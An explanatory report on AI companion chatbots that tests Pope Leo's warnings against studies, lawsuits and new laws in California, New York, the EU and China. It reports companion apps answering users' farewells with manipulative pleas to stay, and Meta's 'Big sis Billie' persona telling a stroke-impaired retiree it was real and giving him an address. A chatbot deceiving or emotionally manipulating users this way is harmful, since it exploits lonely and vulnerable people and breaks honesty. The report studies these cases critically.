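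In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that imitation of care can be particularly risky "where real relationships and emotional bonds are lacking" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Chatbots can't be real friends, Pope Leo tells young people in Rome*). Consistent with this, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that companion users with small social networks who sought emotional support had lower well-being. But this may be because unhappy people have more reason to seek support. Dunn suspects that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly, who have fewer chances than students to meet people. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness declined, but doesn't say whether it had a comparison group. A randomized trial among housebound people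 would test Leo's claim better than this evidence does.

These researchers also did not measure Leo's greatest worry, that people may stop wanting human company. People who eat dinner alone more often might want company less, or they might just have busier evenings.

### Teenagers and the Pope's statistic

The most widely cited figures on teenagers come from a survey published in July 2025 by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media use. Zhang and colleagues describe the survey as nationally representative. It found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a sample of 1,060, with 12% using companions for emotional support, so most of the teenagers who had tried one were apparently not looking for comfort.

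On a visit to a Rome parish on 29 November 2026, Pope Leo told young people he had recently seen a worrying statistic, that a high percentage of the young call a chatbot their best friend. He didn't name his source. Collins, reporting for the Catholic news site Crux, pointed to the Common Sense survey, in which 31% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends (21% rated the two about the same, and 10% found the AI more satisfying).

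The 31% figure differs from the statistic Leo described. A girl can enjoy talking with a chatbot as much as with her friends and still have a best friend at school, and she may not think of the chatbot as a friend at all. Leo may have seen another survey. Until somebody identifies it, the 31% is evidence that a sizable minority of teenagers find the imitation satisfying, which §61 already allows for.

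Leo also told the group that chatbots are "not conscious" and that "we are deceiving ourselves" if we take them for friends. In January he had blamed the systems for being deceptive, but here the mistake is partly the user's. The survey can't show how common that mistake is, because a teenager who finds a chatbot satisfying may still know what it is.

### Whether children carry the habit over

There is little direct evidence for the prediction in §60 that children may carry habits from chatbots over to people. To test it, researchers would have to observe how children treat teachers, parents or friends before and after a period of using a chatbot, and compare them with children who didn't use one. The large trials of loneliness followed adults and university students, and measured how much time participants spent with other people rather than how they treated them.

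The trial with word games comes closest to testing the mechanism that §60 seems to assume, because its designers asked whether anthropomorphism makes a chatbot's influence spread to human relationships. In the chatbot group, participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with people. The word-game group showed no such pattern. These results fit the mechanism, but participants reported the effects themselves, the researchers didn't assign their level of anthropomorphism, and a larger effect isn't necessarily a worse one. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw chatbots as more human often had better social health, the opposite of what the dicasteries fear.

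The student trial offers a small reason for doubt. If people easily confused a chatbot with a person, one might expect them to treat both alike, yet the students returned support more readily to a person than to the chatbot, Sam. But the students were about eighteen and had learned how friendship works long before they met a chatbot. A seven-year-old hasn't had that practice, so the students' behavior is weak evidence of whether §60 is right about young children.

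Zhang and colleagues raise a version of this worry for adults, suggesting that a companion that is always available and attentive could make the give-and-take of human relationships feel like too much effort. They offer this as a possible explanation for their results but did not measure it. Researchers could fairly easily study the example in §60, how pupils see their teachers, in schools that introduce AI tutors in some classes before others.

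## Companion products, human-like design and the rules on it

In several of the trials on loneliness, researchers built the chatbot themselves, so these trials provide little evidence about how commercial companion apps treat their customers. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what such apps do when a user says goodbye.

### Saying goodbye to an app

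The researchers found that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. The proportion rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still reply.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, sending 200 farewells to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by implying that the chatbot would suffer or hinting at something the user would miss. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and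 none of Flourish's.

The study's headline figure of 37% comes from the first five apps, where 374 of 1,000 replies were counted as manipulative. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but the farewells were not real, although the apps were. The definition of manipulation is broad. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a human friend might, while about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

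The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies planned the replies. They could have come from training, developers' instructions or accident, and the researchers don't know whether designers are aware of them. This matters for §62, which condemns using AI to deceive, because a company may not have intended its chatbot's pleas, though it has less of an excuse once somebody has pointed them out.

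In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion, again called Jessie, then said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie replied that it had "one more thing" to say before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The claim that manipulation increases engagement up to 14-fold comes from this result, but the extra time was only 82 seconds.

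Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra replies to the other messages. Enjoyment didn't explain why participants stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative message. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One told the chatbot, Jessie, which was pleading with them to stay, "You have been more than enough." They all knew that Jessie was an AI. Wales's idea of involuntary empathy would explain their politeness, though it may just be habit.

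In a separate experiment, people who read a needy or controlling farewell were more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral one. The "one more thing" message had no such effect. A company that tested its messages would probably drop the needy and controlling farewells but keep "one more thing", the tactic that works best, so customers' complaints won't end its use.

### A death in New Jersey and the Character.AI lawsuits

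*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, documents a case of a chatbot claiming to be human. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose thinking had declined after a stroke, exchanged Facebook messages with "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot answered "I'm REAL", told him it had feelings for him and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell on his way to the train, and he died three days later.

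The transcript shows that Meta had disclosed, in a way, that Billie was an AI. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the persona's name in small type, near a blue check mark like the one Meta uses to signal an authentic profile. Meta's internal rules, which the company acknowledged were authentic, did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people. Four months later, Billie gave a Reuters reporter similar reassurances.

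How far the chatbot caused the death is less certain. Wongbandue was already confused and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood, and the fall was an accident. His daughter thinks an honest answer would "probably" have deterred him, which seems right, but nobody can check. But the case is a very clear breach of the rule in §62 against presenting AI as a person, regardless of what happened afterwards.

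The cases against Character.AI rest more on allegation. Horwitz reports that the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company, alleging that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character caused his suicide. The company declined to comment on the suit, but said that it prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people and that it had added safeguards for children. Other private lawsuits allege that its chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm, and American states and foreign regulators have opened investigations, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If the company's account of its notices is accurate, these cases are more about what a child may come to feel for a character than about children mistaking software for a human.

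Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and state regulators are opposing it. Users' characters and chat histories would pass to the new owner, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not. Neither the bankruptcy nor the sale is evidence that the allegations are true, but they do show that a companion, unlike a friend, can be sold with a court's approval, along with everything the user has confided in it.

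Journalists and lawyers find these cases because something went terribly wrong, so the cases can't show how often that happens. They also can't show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. They can show that a particular failure is possible, which may be reason enough to fix it in a product with millions of users.

### What makes a chatbot seem human

Companies make chatbots seem human through a number of separate design choices, and these have different effects.

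A name and a persona give the user a consistent character to talk to. The Turing test and loneliness experiments showed that a persona can also help a chatbot pass as human, and that a warm one makes users feel heard. Users of Character.AI have created millions of chatbots, some of which imitate parents, girlfriends or therapists, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 300 (Padilla)*. A chatbot girlfriend may deceive nobody, but a chatbot therapist could mislead a user about the quality of its advice even if she knows that it is software, a danger that §62 doesn't mention.

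In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, people who used voice fared no worse than people who used text, and somewhat better at moderate levels of use. The evidence doesn't single out a human voice as the most worrying feature.

A companion app's memory lets a user continue yesterday's conversation without explaining her divorce again. It also makes her less likely to leave, because a rival app would have no record of what she said. This bears on §63, because an app that stores everything can more easily take the place of a friend who forgets things. It has little to do with the deception in §62, since the software really has stored her words.

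A companion's claims to have feelings conflict most directly with what the dicasteries teach about empathy. Such claims may not be very good for business either. In the farewell experiment, Jessie's plea that she existed solely for the user and needed the user produced an average of 0.93 further messages, far fewer than the hook, which contained no claim to feelings. But the participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might find the plea harder to ignore.

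Some companions also start conversations. A notification reading "I missed you" could reach Marta, the hypothetical user from earlier, while she is at dinner with friends, so this feature is relevant to §63 as well as to the question of deception. The farewell study didn't test this feature. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast episode with De Freitas and others, traces the idea back to the Tamagotchi, a toy pet that beeped for care. Its owners responded even though they knew it was a toy.

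Many customers come mainly for romantic role-play. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites earlier research by De Freitas that found about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. The dicasteries' warning about deception explicitly covers sexuality, but an adult who asks for a romance and knows he is talking to an AI isn't obviously deceived. Wongbandue's case was different because he never asked for a romance. De Freitas and colleagues recount that users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play, so removing a human-like feature can also hurt people who already depend on it.

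### How human should a chatbot be?

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. He has called for norms and laws against AI that seems conscious. He worries that people will come to believe these systems are conscious and campaign for their rights, so he wants developers to build systems that don't claim to feel or suffer and that remind users they are dealing with AI.

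The main objection to such a rule is that researchers don't yet know whether chatbots have feelings, and a chatbot trained never to claim feelings would deny having them even if it had them. The dicasteries can accept this drawback, since they think no AI will ever have feelings. Others can still accept the rule for now, because a chatbot trained to claim feelings gives no better evidence of whether it has them.

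A more modest proposal is to make chatbots less human by default and let adults choose more human-like ones. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, works at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit whose guidelines on chatbots for children caution against those that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection or initiate sexual talk. She told Horwitz that ranting to a chatbot about one's day, or asking it for advice without judgment, isn't inherently bad, but she objects to companies profiting from blurring the line between a relationship and a product. A less human default would have protected Wongbandue without preventing anyone else from seeking romance. The drawback is that a businesslike chatbot gives lonely people less short-term relief than a warm one.

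Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends warm companions by saying that most people have fewer friends than they would like. He thinks chatbots probably won't replace human relationships and expects the stigma of befriending them to fade. The French trial, in which people who talked to AI every day ate more dinners alone, counts against the first prediction. But the need he describes is real, and users of companion apps report relief. Even Wongbandue's widow, Linda, told Horwitz that it would be fine for AI to help a depressed person out of a slump, though she questioned why it had to flirt.

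Flourish offers some support for her distinction between comfort and flirtation, since it is a supportive companion and let users leave all 200 times. But it is also a public benefit corporation, and unlike the other five apps, it sold no premium extras at the time of the study. One app isn't enough to tell whether the design or the business model explains the result. If it was the business model, telling other companies to change their chatbots' tone may do little while longer conversations bring in more money.

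### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly begun with disclosure. The table compares the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Passing as human | Minors | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled | AI notice, break reminders, limits on sexual content | Not covered |
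| California, Adam's Law | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 | Operators must try to prevent claims to be human, for children | Its main purpose | Covered for children |
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours | No separate rules | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Notice unless the AI is obvious | No separate rules | Not covered |
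| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Notice to all users | No virtual partners or relatives | Covered for everyone |
| US GUARD Act | Federal proposal from October 2025 | Would require repeated notice | Would ban companions for minors | Only through that ban |

SB 243, which AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking a companion is human. The EU's duty has a similar exception when an observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. These standards suit most users but work badly for someone like Wongbandue, whose condition left him less able to reason than the person the legislators had in mind. Meta could have argued that its label was enough for a reasonable reader, though Billie's insistence that she was real would have weakened the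 argument.

New York requires a notice at the beginning of a conversation and at least every three hours, without relying on that test. But Wongbandue had an opening notice of sorts, and his whole exchange with Billie was only about a thousand words, so he might never have reached a three-hour reminder. A rule that chatbots must answer truthfully when asked whether they are human would have fitted his case better.

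Even a perfect disclosure rule would not address the concern in §63. Suppose Marta's companion app tells her every hour that it is an AI, and she believes it. The company has satisfied the rule in §62 against presenting AI as a person. The app can still remember her troubles, message her during dinner and ask her to stay when she says goodnight, until she stops calling her friends. SB 243 requires every operator to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, but a user can lose her friends without being at risk of either.

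China's measures come closest to addressing the concern in §63. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes them article by article. Providers may not design services to replace real social interaction, induce dependence or damage users' real relationships. They must end the service promptly when a user asks to leave and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation, so it would seem to be illegal for a companion to answer a goodbye with "one more thing". The measures also impose political censorship by prohibiting content that violates "socialist core values". The fines are small for a large company, at most about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

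In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares the United States and China, using the Chinese draft. Xin argues that New York and California let users decide what form these relationships take and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats the user as vulnerable and the relationship as a matter for society. The contrast was fair for SB 243 but is now less sharp, because California intervenes much further where children are concerned.

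The newer California statute is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers nearly every design feature discussed above except voice. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, from simulating romantic interest, and from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Memory and notifications are off by default, and a child may chat for at most two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting.

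Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Companies that exclude minors avoid most of the other duties. The statute repeals SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules start in July, so children in California may have less protection for six months.

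In January 2026, Pope Leo asked for regulation to protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots. Adam's Law and the Chinese measures both do some of this, but the resemblance isn't evidence of Vatican influence, because the Chinese authorities had independently identified emotional dependence as a risk and the Californians were responding to a death in their own state.

The federal GUARD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further than California by banning companions for minors. Like Adam's Law, it would give adults little protection beyond disclosure. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford warned against this focus on minors, arguing that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable and that age checks don't help them. China requires providers to guide elderly users on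 healthy use and display prominent warnings of the risks. In California, a 76-year-old man has no such protection unless the company chooses to treat all its users as children.
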